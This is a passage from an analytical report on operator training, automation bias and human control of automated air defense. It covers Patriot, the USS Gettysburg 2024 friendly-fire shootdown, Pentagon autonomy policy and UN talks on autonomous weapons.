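More detailed public results are available for a coordination course that the contractor Alphatech tested for TADMUS. Team members can ask each other for information and confirm that they have received it when they aren't busy, but this takes too long when everyone is overloaded. The course therefore taught people to anticipate what information their teammates would need and to pass it on without being asked. They also learned to notice when a teammate was struggling and to take over some of the work.

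Green (1994), in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, analyzed the part of this experiment that took place at the Naval Postgraduate School, where he was one of the student participants. Of the six five-person teams, two received no relevant training. Two took the course, which included videos of good and bad teamwork and two practice scenarios. The other two took the same course, but their tactical action officers also had to summarize the situation for their teams every three minutes. Each team went through a low-stress and a high-stress scenario both before and after the training.

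Trained observers rated the teams' performance. The untrained teams scored about the same both times, while both kinds of trained team improved at both levels of stress. Training had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.011). Based on the figures in Green's table, it explained about 38% of the variation in later scores that remained after accounting for earlier scores and stress level.

The evidence for this apparently large effect is limited because Green's analysis used 24 scores from only six teams, with two observers rating each team in two scenarios. Scores for the same team are likely to be similar, so they provide less evidence than scores from 24 separate teams would. Each condition also had only two teams, so one unusually good team could have made a big difference. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty's 1999 paper, the main journal article on the training, also reported that trained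 teams improved and did better than the control group.

It is less clear what "better" means. The observers used a performance index, and Johnston and colleagues later acknowledged that getting raters to agree on it was a major challenge. The scenarios also left many ambiguous aircraft unexplained, and the experimenters weren't mainly interested in whether a team's decisions were right. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that a short course can improve how a team works together, but they don't show that trained teams would shoot down fewer airliners.

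The level of stress had no clear effect on performance (p = 0.402), so the experiment can't show that the training protected teams from stress. Six teams may have been too few to reveal any harm. Extra contacts and more ambiguous information may also not put much strain on officers who know they are in a laboratory, whereas the crew of Vincennes had gunboats attacking their ship.

### Questioning the story and reviewing the watch

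Cohen and Freeman's critical-thinking training, based on their model of how officers check a first impression, was aimed more directly at the kind of mistake the Vincennes crew made. In one exercise, an officer had to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had shown the assessment to be wrong, then explain how the same evidence could have arisen. An officer sure that a track was an F-14 would have to explain how an airliner could produce the same evidence.

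McCarthy and colleagues list critical-thinking training, stress exposure training and team leader training among the methods that experiments had shown to work. They worked on the program themselves. They don't give the size of the benefits in their summary, so it is hard to tell which method deserves the most time.

Johnston and colleagues describe how the Navy planned to combine several of these methods. Officers would spend two and a half hours on a computer course in decision making that drew on Cohen's work, and half an hour learning to recognize good and bad teamwork. They would then run a scenario as a team and review it with the help of an instructor, who could replay it and pause at important moments, such as when a suspicious aircraft came within weapons range before leaving its own country's airspace. After a second scenario, the student acting as commanding officer would lead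 the review, and the team would have to recall for itself what it had done well and badly.

This practice, called team self-correction, gives officers some of the feedback they rarely get at sea. A petty officer who had reported that the aircraft was diving could see in a replay that it had been climbing the whole time. The replay could also serve as cross-training, in which people learn about their teammates' jobs, because everyone would see the displays the senior officers had used. Johnston and colleagues cite research in which teams communicated better when members knew what information the others needed.

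The TADMUS courses would have taken about 12½ hours in total. The combined version took about 5½, partly because it concentrated on decisions and teamwork rather than stress management. Almost any crew could fit that into its schedule, but a few hours of instruction may not have lasting effects. Green's teams went straight from training to the test scenarios, so their scores don't measure what they would have remembered three months into a deployment.

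### What Patriot crews were practicing

The Army's problem with Patriot arose partly because crews had been practicing the wrong things. Hawley found that units trained for air battles much as they trained to pack up and set up their equipment. This works for setting up a launcher, where the steps are always the same. But in an air battle, a crew that has mastered the steps may not notice that the situation calls for different ones.

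Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" to describe how crews and commanders can come to believe they are ready for combat because they do well on drills. Evaluations reinforce this belief because they test only the drills. He adds that the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews after the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Science Board wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises.

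The Army Research Laboratory's work on Patriot continued for about three years after Major General Vane's request in 2004. Hawley and his colleagues wrote one guide to designing systems that people can supervise and another to training the supervisors. They also found that the crews in the 2006 test of Patriot's new software were so poorly prepared because the unit's training standards were too low, it spent too little time on air battles, and the reviews after exercises gave crews poor feedback. The Army's own evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the existing training standard provided. Testers coped with the crews' weaknesses partly by rewriting the test events.

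If the test had revealed a fault in the radar, the program manager would have had to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator would have checked on progress. Nobody had to do this for a fault in training. The evaluator could report the problem to the commands responsible for training, but had no authority to demand a plan. Hawley also found that officials often dismissed human performance problems as training issues to fix later, and that most were never fixed. This helps explain why the same weaknesses kept appearing in tests.

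By 2007 the Army was revising its training to include more active thinking, and an air defense battalion had tried a reconfigurable simulator, which Hawley called a tentative first step. But ten years later, Hawley reported that courses and unit training were not much longer, and that most of the changes, including the exercises based on events in 2003, were additions to the old curriculum. The Army had not adopted the new approaches researchers had recommended, and it was still moving operators to other jobs too soon.

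### Why more automation can mean more training

In the 1950s, RAND's researchers saw signs that automation could increase the skill that operators needed. The Air Force was beginning to replace its manual direction centers with SAGE, a network in which computers did many of the crew's tasks. Marzocco wrote that SAGE demanded more skill and closer teamwork than the manual system, and that it needed more people, with over 100 officers and airmen in a center's crew. His division was being paid to train those crews, so he had an interest in saying this, but Hawley reached a similar conclusion about Patriot half a century later.

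Hawley argues that automation changes what operators have to know. Someone who runs a system by hand needs to know what to do next, but a supervisor also needs to know what the computer is about to do, why, and when it tends to be wrong. A drill can teach an operator to bring a launcher to ready when ordered, but not to recognize when obeying will fire a missile. Each new feature adds more interactions like this, and operators may forget the ones they rarely need.

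Not all automation increases the need for training. Operators can safely forget how to do a task if the computer does it so reliably that nobody ever has to check its work or take over. Patriot did not classify tracks that reliably.

### Practicing for the case nobody expects

Simulators are the obvious place to learn about rare failures, because a mistaken launch there doesn't kill anyone. Hawley accepts that trainees need "tough cases", but he points out that extreme situations are the hardest to train for, even though they are the ones in which a skilled person most needs to intervene.

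Instructors can only write exercises about failures they have thought of. After 2003 it was easy to write one in which interference creates a false missile track, but before the war someone would have had to imagine the false track, the launchers on standby and the ambiguous order together. A simulator that runs on the same assumptions as the real system may also leave out the failure, since engineers can't simulate a fault they don't know about.

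Crews also learn to expect software errors if exercises include them too often. If the software mislabels a track in half of all exercises, crews will look for the error and may become too slow to fire when a real missile arrives. If errors are as rare in training as in combat, most crews will finish training without seeing one. A sensible compromise is to vary the failures, mix them with plenty of correct labels, and judge crews on how they investigated a track as well as on whether they fired. This could teach them a way of checking that also works on failures the instructors never thought of, though there is little public evidence on how well such a skill carries over to real air defense.

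### Could a battery work like a flight deck?

Hawley thinks Patriot units should become more like what Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call high-reliability organizations, which do complicated, dangerous work with very few serious accidents. Examples include air traffic control centers, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Their members stay wary even when everything seems to be going well, and try to catch small errors before they become large. In a Patriot unit like this, the crew would treat a false track during a quiet shift as a warning about the next shift, and a junior operator would expect to be thanked for questioning a label.

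Researchers chose these organizations for their good safety records, which may come from their habits or from other advantages. Air traffic controllers and deck crews do their real work every day and soon see the results, while a Patriot crew may never fire at an enemy. A flight deck's reputation for safety also doesn't extend to everyone around it. In 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on aircraft belonging to the carrier it was escorting.

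Hawley also calls the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in certain complicated systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways. If Perrow's theory applies to Patriot, a more careful organization might have fewer accidents but could not eliminate them. Commanders would then have a reason to limit automatic firing however good their crews were.

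The Army's personnel system is a more immediate obstacle. It takes time to build a wary crew, and several high-reliability organizations have had to develop cultures that put them at odds with their parent organizations. Suppose a Patriot operator needs 12 months at the console to become proficient and moves on after 18. Only a third of operators would be proficient at any given time, and about 44% of randomly paired two-person crews would have no proficient member. If operators stayed for 36 months, two-thirds would be proficient and only 11% of crews would have no proficient member.

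These numbers are invented, but they show how much a unit could gain from longer assignments without improving its courses. Aircraft carriers also replace many of their young sailors every year, yet they can stay reliable, partly because newcomers work beside experienced people on a deck that is busy almost every day at sea. A Patriot battery has much less real work to learn from, so it depends more on good exercises and on keeping experienced people. Longer assignments might cause those people to fall behind in a career system that rewards moving on.

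## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on friendly aircraft in 2024?

Experienced operators also need practice with the units they will fight beside. USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, ran air defense for the carrier strike group, the formation of warships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before it shot down one of the carrier's jets. The Navy had planned ten days of training at sea for the whole group, but a shortage of refueling ships cut this to two, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). A strike group official told investigators that the group never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

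The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, almost a year after the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the findings in one sentence, so most of the public detail comes from reporters who read the 152-page report.

### The evening of 21 December

The carrier Truman had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and Gettysburg had arrived on 18 December. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships there for about a year. Around 5 p.m. Greenwich Mean Time on 21 December, Truman launched its first strikes against the Houthis.

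Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes. The watch team in its combat information center didn't understand the timing, how the aircraft would return or how the Houthis might respond. According to Air Force Times, the air and missile defense commander hadn't fully approved the air wing's briefing on air defense, and some units never received it.

The Houthis hit back sooner than expected, so commanders switched some strike aircraft to defending the ships. This surprised Gettysburg's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to raise concerns. The change probably also made it harder for his crew to track which friendly aircraft were in the air and when they would come back.

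Meanwhile, Link 16, the radio network on which ships and aircraft share positions and identities, failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The strike group spent several hours defending itself, Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea*. It shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones and had reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

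Link 16 was working again more than two hours before Gettysburg fired, so the long outage can't explain the mistake by itself. But the investigators found that the link had performed badly for weeks and had dropped out repeatedly in the days and hours before the ship fired. The ship also had trouble with the messages in which each aircraft on the network reports its own position and identity. These messages could have identified the returning jets even without IFF.

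### How two jets became cruise missiles

Several problems coincided as the defending aircraft flew back to the carrier. The watch in Gettysburg's combat information center was changing. The crew reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots because one of the ship's helicopters was landing. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft could have filled the gap, but it was having radar trouble. The sailors who had just come on watch didn't know that the ship's IFF equipment was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

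TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report's list of intermittent IFF faults. The display sometimes showed outdated information or left out replies in Mode 5, the current encrypted military mode, and the equipment sometimes failed to match IFF data with tracks from the network that pools the ships' radar data. An intermittent fault can be harder to deal with than a complete breakdown because the equipment works often enough for people to keep trusting it.

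A crew that doesn't know its equipment is failing to show replies from friendly aircraft can badly overestimate the danger when a reply is missing. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 friendly aircraft and one missile are approaching. If working equipment fails to show a reply from 2% of friendly aircraft, a track without a reply has about a 71% chance of being the missile. If a fault hides half of the friendly replies, the chance falls to 9%. In signal detection terms, the fault lowered the crew's sensitivity, and they had no reason to compensate by raising their criterion for calling a track hostile.

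They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. Some radio messages had gone unacknowledged as the jets returned, though it isn't clear how much this contributed. If no friendly aircraft were in the air, anything flying toward the ships had to be an enemy, whether or not the IFF worked. Two of the jets, both F/A-18F Super Hornets, appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. A jet landing on a carrier flies toward the ships and descends, as such a missile might. The second jet was poor evidence of an attack because the crew's mistaken beliefs applied to both aircraft, but it may have looked like confirmation.

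The investigation attributes part of the error to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. It also says "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the jets were friendly, though press accounts don't list them. The crew may have interpreted that information in light of what they already believed, as the officers on Vincennes did.

### Two missiles and almost five minutes

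Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m., when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea. The first jet was returning from a refueling mission. Its two aviators saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was chasing a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile turned toward them, and both survived by ejecting just before it hit.

The second jet was approaching the carrier about a minute behind the first. Its crew had seen the explosion and then watched another missile turn toward them. The pilot switched on the afterburners and tried to outrun it, keeping a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

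At 11:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, apparently an officer on the strike group's staff and not Hodges, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. TWZ also reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to stop, and that the carrier and the cruiser gave the aircrews conflicting information.

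Most of the delay, though alarming, came after both missiles were in the air. To prevent the second launch, an order would have had to reach the cruiser within about a minute of the first warning. The investigators still found that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. A prompt order would have mattered even after that minute, because the cruiser had also targeted a third friendly aircraft, although it never fired at it.

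### What the investigators blamed

According to the report quoted by Air Force Times, Hodges had "low situational awareness" and his watch team couldn't restore it. The explanation isn't circular, because the investigators also identified what the crew didn't know: which aircraft were still flying, and that their IFF was unreliable. A crew can check both before it has to decide whether to fire.

The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and lack of proficiency.

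Investigators also criticized a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. They concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. That may well be true of the group as a whole, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the sailors who had just come on watch, since people who share their captain's mistaken view of the situation have no reason to contradict him. Several watchstanders told investigators that the IFF often failed, so people aboard knew about the problem in general. The failure to tell the new watch about it came before any forceful backup was needed.

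Fatigue may also have contributed. The report says that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's ability to understand what was happening, and Business Insider mentions fatigue as a possible factor. Neither account includes measurements of the crew's fatigue.

The Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions in the public report. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) calls it the most heavily redacted of four reports on the carrier's deployment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, a senior official said the consequences for those involved could range from losing a watch qualification to proceedings under military law, but told reporters, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those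 results to the world." Hodges left his command in January 2025. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour and that the public report doesn't indicate whether the Navy fired him.

### Fifty-five million dollars and 15 initiatives

The Navy says it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the incident. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem was partly one of interoperability with other systems and that it affected more than cruisers. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, but this is hard to reconcile with the faults it lists, unless it means that they were in software.

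The IFF problem alone didn't make a shootdown inevitable. More than 30 American warships took part in the fighting in the region, and if many of them had the same problem, their crews usually worked around it or were lucky. Gettysburg's crew were also short of practice with the carrier and didn't know the plan for the aircraft's return.

The Navy has also started 15 initiatives in its combat training organization. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units so they could change their practices. The dollar figure and the number of initiatives measure the Navy's effort, but not whether another crew would now catch the error. A better test would be an exercise in which the IFF fails intermittently, the watch changes and aircraft return at an unexpected time. A senior official admitted he couldn't say with full confidence that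 the Navy had addressed everything that could go wrong.

### Gettysburg and the Patriot batteries

The Gettysburg incident resembles the 2003 loss of the Tornado more than the loss of the F/A-18 that same year, because a person decided to launch the missile.

| | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 | Super Hornet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed target | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | Anti-ship cruise missile |
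| Source of the mistake | Software with broad criteria | A false or mislabeled track | Apparently the crew's reading of an "unknown" track |
| What might have corrected it | An IFF reply, or a data link the battery lacked | A check on whether the missile existed | Working IFF, or knowing that jets were still returning |
| How the launch happened | The crew fired | The computer fired when a launcher became ready | The captain decided to fire |

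A rule requiring human approval would not by itself have saved the Super Hornet, because the commanding officer had approved the shot. The Aegis operators Montgomery interviewed thought the commanding officer should make that decision. But the investigators found that Gettysburg's crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's information, which a crew can do even when it refuses to let a computer fire.

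Automatic firing wouldn't necessarily have been safer. Under a doctrine statement to engage any unidentified, approaching track without an IFF reply, Aegis might have fired at the same two jets, and possibly at the third. The crew's decision not to fire may have saved the third aircraft, although the public accounts don't explain why they made it.

The software seems to have played a different part in this error than in the Tornado case. Patriot misclassified the Tornado as a missile, whereas the label "unknown" on Gettysburg fairly described what the system could establish, and people apparently judged the aircraft to be hostile. Better classification software might therefore have helped less than a display that distinguished an aircraft that hadn't replied from one whose reply the ship might have lost.

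Other countries' forces also make this kind of mistake, and so do fighter pilots. According to Business Insider, a German warship targeted an American MQ-9 drone by mistake in February 2024, but a radar malfunction kept the ship's missiles from reaching the drone. In March 2026 the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait, and press reports attribute the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot.

Unlike the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado, Gettysburg was protecting the carrier on which the jets were about to land, and someone on board the carrier was presumably expecting them. The cruiser's crew could have asked whether any aircraft were still airborne, ideally before the new watch took over and an unknown track appeared.

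## What have weapons policy and AI decision aids taken from this evidence?

The main American policy on automated weapons does not require a person to approve every shot. Such a requirement is a common proposal for making these weapons safer, but it would not have saved the Super Hornet. The Department of Defense issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An official quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023) called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

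The phrase covers judgment made long before a shot, such as when a captain writes firing rules. But Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the phrase as ambiguous and the revision as a missed chance to clarify it. The vagueness is partly justified, because a Patriot crew might have five minutes to consider an aircraft and no time to consider a hypersonic missile. Still, someone has to decide what is appropriate for a particular weapon in a particular place, or nobody can tell whether its crew has enough control.

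### Patriot's failures and the directive's rules

The directive is more specific about displays, testing and training. Several of its rules address problems that investigators found in Patriot.

| Rule in the 2023 directive | Related problem with Patriot | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operators must find the controls easy to understand, for example because they show what the operator has to do and what the system will do | An order to ready the launchers caused one to fire | Whether the display must warn of what an order will do in the current mode |
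| Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts | Tests revealed mislabeled tracks, but nobody tested whether crews could catch them | How many of the machine's errors a crew must catch |
| Officials must watch for changes in the design or surroundings that call for new tests | Firing logic from a nuclear missile defense ended up in busy airspace | How much more friendly traffic counts as a change |
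| The armed services must establish training and procedures for each system | Crews practiced drills and met few surprises | How much experience an operator needs |

These rules closely match the Patriot research, but that doesn't prove the drafters took them from it. At least one drafter knows the cases well. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, according to *NOTEWORTHY*, his commentary on the revision (Scharre 2023). His 2018 book *Army of None* discusses the Patriot shootdowns in detail, though it came out six years after the directive.

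The training rule looks the weakest. Hawley found that nobody had to produce a plan when a test exposed a fault in training. An armed service could set up the kind of short course he criticized and still formally comply with the directive.

Another rule requires the system to complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or get more input from the operator if it can't. This would help with a missile that flies past its zone, but not with the two jets in 2003, because Patriot hit them about where and when it was supposed to be hitting missiles.

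### An exception for air defense

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and it requires a second approval before the weapons are fielded. It exempts some operator-supervised weapons from these approvals, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more weapons than the defenders can deal with one at a time. The exempt weapons must be intended for use against objects, not people, and they must still go through the ordinary approval process and follow the rules on displays, testing and training.

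Patriot in automatic mode fits this description well, so the weapon whose supervision failed most conspicuously belongs to a class that gets a lighter review. The exception isn't unreasonable, because these weapons protect people who might otherwise die, and nobody has time to deliberate over each incoming missile. But it depends on the weapon's intended use. Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, and the danger arose because thousands of friendly flights were operating around it. Limiting the targets to objects didn't help either, because the computer had mistaken an aircraft with two people inside for a missile.

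Classifying a weapon as "supervised" also doesn't ensure that anyone is supervising it. If the crew involved in the F-16 incident had really taken cover and left the system on automatic, the battery was operating without supervision.

### Where the directive stands in late 2026

The Pentagon may soon change its 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave it 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to be public, so the 2023 version probably still applies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need only an update, though people disagree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

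Pentagon policy has changed faster in other documents. In April the armed forces approved, but did not release, new doctrine on choosing targets. Bloomberg reporters saw a copy, and NDTV published their account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and anticipates systems in which AI starts an action while a person monitors it. This shift to "on the loop" would apply to targeting in general, not just missile defense. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

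A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is hard to reconcile with Patriot's automatic mode unless "AI" excludes older software that follows rules written by programmers. The distinction would make little difference to pilots' safety, because software of that older kind misclassified the Tornado.

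### "Meaningful human control" in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts certain kinds of weapon. Many of them use the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The United States prefers to speak of human judgment. In a 2018 working paper for the talks, it argued that an operator could control every part of a weapon but exercise almost no judgment, by only pressing a button whenever the machine recommended a strike.

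Hawley feared that Patriot crews would be reduced to pressing buttons. The American delegation used this kind of operator to argue against making human control the standard, while campaigners draw the opposite lesson. Bode and Watts treat such operators as evidence that control over air defense has already eroded, and want a treaty to restore it. Both sides accept that having a person at the console guarantees very little, but they disagree about whether earlier judgment, by the people who design the weapon and decide where to use it, can make up for that. By 2025 the draft text under discussion called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which each side can interpret in its own way.

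Air defense is also the usual example of an autonomous weapon that most people can accept. Laurent Gisel, who heads the Red Cross unit on weapons, used it in an interview in Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), saying that warships have had automatic missile defenses for decades and that their crews supervise without approving each shot. He thought these defenses posed limited risk to civilians when used on the high seas against missiles with a recognizable signature. He was more worried about offensive weapons that search for targets, such as munitions that circle until they find an enemy radar, because the radar might be on a site that civilians also use.

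Gisel's conditions matter more than his example. Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf under an air route, and Gettysburg was beside a carrier whose jets were returning. Both crews thought the aircraft they faced was attacking. Neither shootdown was automatic, so the incidents don't refute Gisel, but they show that warships often operate where his conditions don't hold.

The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 include limits on the type of target, the area and duration of use, and use near civilians. It also wants people to be able to supervise a weapon effectively and turn it off in time. Commanders can set most of these limits before an attack. The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply, because a treaty would have to specify whether it requires predicting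 the kinds of error a weapon could make or each individual error. Experts had warned of the kind of error Patriot made over Iraq, but they could not have said which aircraft it would hit.

### The November 2026 conference

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and ended early on Saturday the 21st without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement finished by the end of 2026. The conference gave a group of government experts two years to work out an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement".

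Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, and that the final negotiations ran past four in the morning.

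The Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee the month before to call for negotiations. That majority could take the subject to another forum, where no single country has a veto. But a treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the main makers and users of automated air defense.

### Did the Navy have the answer?

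*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on the same evidence. It traces automation bias to three sources: users, with Tesla drivers as the example; technical design, with Airbus and Boeing cockpits; and organizations, with the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. The two services had similar technology, but the Army trained its crews to trust automatic operation, while the Navy kept people firmly in charge of firing. The study concludes that an organization's training and rules can encourage or restrain automation bias. It recommends qualification standards for users, consistent design of controls, and regular reviews of whether an organization's policies still suit what its systems can do.

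This comparison covers only two organizations, and they differ in more than their attitude to automation. An Aegis cruiser has a room full of specialists and several kinds of sensor, while the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a cramped shelter and one poor radio link. Patriot's main targets in Iraq were ballistic missiles, which leave much less time to respond than most aircraft do. The Army might have had accidents in 2003 even with the Navy's habits.

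The study came out in November 2024, and Gettysburg fired on the two Super Hornets the next month. The shootdown supports part of the contrast. The Navy did keep the decision with the captain, and no computer had labeled the jets as missiles. But although the crew were unwilling to let the machine fire, they trusted its display when it showed no friendly reply.

The Navy's practice therefore seems to protect against unintended launches, such as the Patriot launch that destroyed the F/A-18 in Hawley's account. It gives less protection when people intend to fire but are wrong about the target. An organization that worries mainly about trusting automatic firing may overlook how much its crews trust the automation that supplies their information, because that automation doesn't appear to make decisions.

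Ranking the services by their accidents would also be a mistake without knowing how many friendly aircraft each had flown near its ships or batteries, for how long, and under how many attacks. Nobody has published those figures for Aegis in the Red Sea.

### A little knowledge of AI

Whether qualification standards help depends partly on how knowledge changes people's trust. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). In this case, the research and the policy are linked through Horowitz, who had headed the Pentagon policy office that handled the 2023 revision of the directive.

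Researchers surveyed representative samples totaling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more experience tended to trust it too much, and this overtrust leveled off among those who knew AI best. Task difficulty, self-confidence and how the aid was described also made a difference.

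The Patriot crews of 2003 seem to fit this curve, since they had enough training to operate the system and trust it but not enough to know where it went wrong. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Horowitz and Kahn could randomly assign the advice participants received but not their past experience with AI. People who know a lot about AI may also be more skeptical by temperament or better educated, so a course on AI wouldn't necessarily make others respond as they do. The participants were also members of the public who faced no missile threat, and general knowledge of AI is different from knowing that a particular radar produces false tracks when another battery is nearby.

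The result is a reason not to rely on the short familiarization course that often comes with new equipment. If the curve holds for soldiers, an afternoon of successful demonstrations could move a wary beginner to the point where people trust the machine most despite understanding it least.

### AI in battle management

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, the work of deciding which unit should deal with which target, and with what. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, described a network of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) that would give commanders better information faster. The Pentagon said the tools would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, but would not select or attack targets on their own. The announcement was general, and official statements give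 little detail about air defense.

The Air Force has been testing such tools in a series of experiments called DASH. It reported that in one 2025 experiment, software proposed responses to battle-management problems in under ten seconds and produced about 30 times as many options as teams working without it. That September, Major General Robert Claude, who was involved in the program, told reporters that not all of the software's options were workable.

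Producing options quickly helps only if someone can check them. Suppose software offers 90 options where a team would have thought of three. An officer who takes ten seconds to read each one would need 15 minutes to get through them all. In practice the officer will look at the top few, so the software's ranking largely determines which options the officer considers.

The problem also probably wasn't a shortage of options. In the interviews with Aegis officers, more than half of the decisions were about what was happening, and officers hardly ever compared courses of action. The crews in the Vincennes, Patriot and Gettysburg incidents all had a way to respond to an attack, but they were wrong about whether there was an attack. An aid that gathered the evidence on a track's identity and showed which reports came from the same source would be closer to what those crews needed.

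Some older findings should apply to AI aids however the software works. If one track in thousands is hostile, most of the alarms from even an excellent classifier will be false unless it requires very strong evidence. Two AI agents that agree because they use the same faulty radar data do not provide independent confirmation, and the same may have been true of the two Patriot batteries. A recommendation without reasons is still harder to check than a display of the facts.

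Other findings may not carry over as well. Participants in the vigilance experiments watched and waited, while someone who questions an AI assistant during a shift has more to do and may stay more alert. Software that learns from examples could also be better than Patriot's fixed criteria at recognizing an airplane that behaves oddly, which would raise the system's sensitivity and leave crews fewer errors to catch.

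But learned software is harder to supervise in one respect. People could state, criticize and narrow Patriot's overly broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody can read the criteria of a large neural network in the same way. The network's behavior may also change with each update, so an operator whose trust was well calibrated before an update could trust it too much or too little afterward. An assistant's fluent explanations may also lead operators to trust it more than its evidence justifies. In Dzindolet's research, even a true explanation of why an aid might fail increased unwarranted trust.

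### The case for delegating more

A strong argument for more automation is that human approval can be too slow to stop a large attack. Suppose 30 attack drones approach a base at 50 meters per second. The defenders can first engage them at 10 km and have to stop them by 2 km, which leaves 160 seconds. One operator who needs 15 seconds to check and approve each target can approve only ten of the 30 in time. More operators would help, but the enemy could offset them by sending more drones. The new targeting doctrine states more generally that the speed of future warfare, and rivals' advances in AI, may require "completely autonomous systems".

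The evidence from air defense mostly supports this for a real mass attack. Even Hawley accepts that a crew couldn't approve every shot in a large salvo, and mistakes make up a smaller share of engagements when most of the objects in the air are hostile.

But the directive has allowed for such attacks since 2012, so they are a reason to loosen it only if the existing exception is too narrow. Speed is also a weaker argument outside defense. A ship's crew has seconds to respond because the attacker chose the moment, while a headquarters planning a strike usually chooses its own timing and can often wait an hour to find out what is in the building.

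Even in defense, someone has to recognize when a mass attack starts and ends. If a system stays on automatic because a salvo might come, as Patriot did in Iraq, its engagements are more likely to be mistakes during quiet periods, when nearly everything it could hit is friendly.

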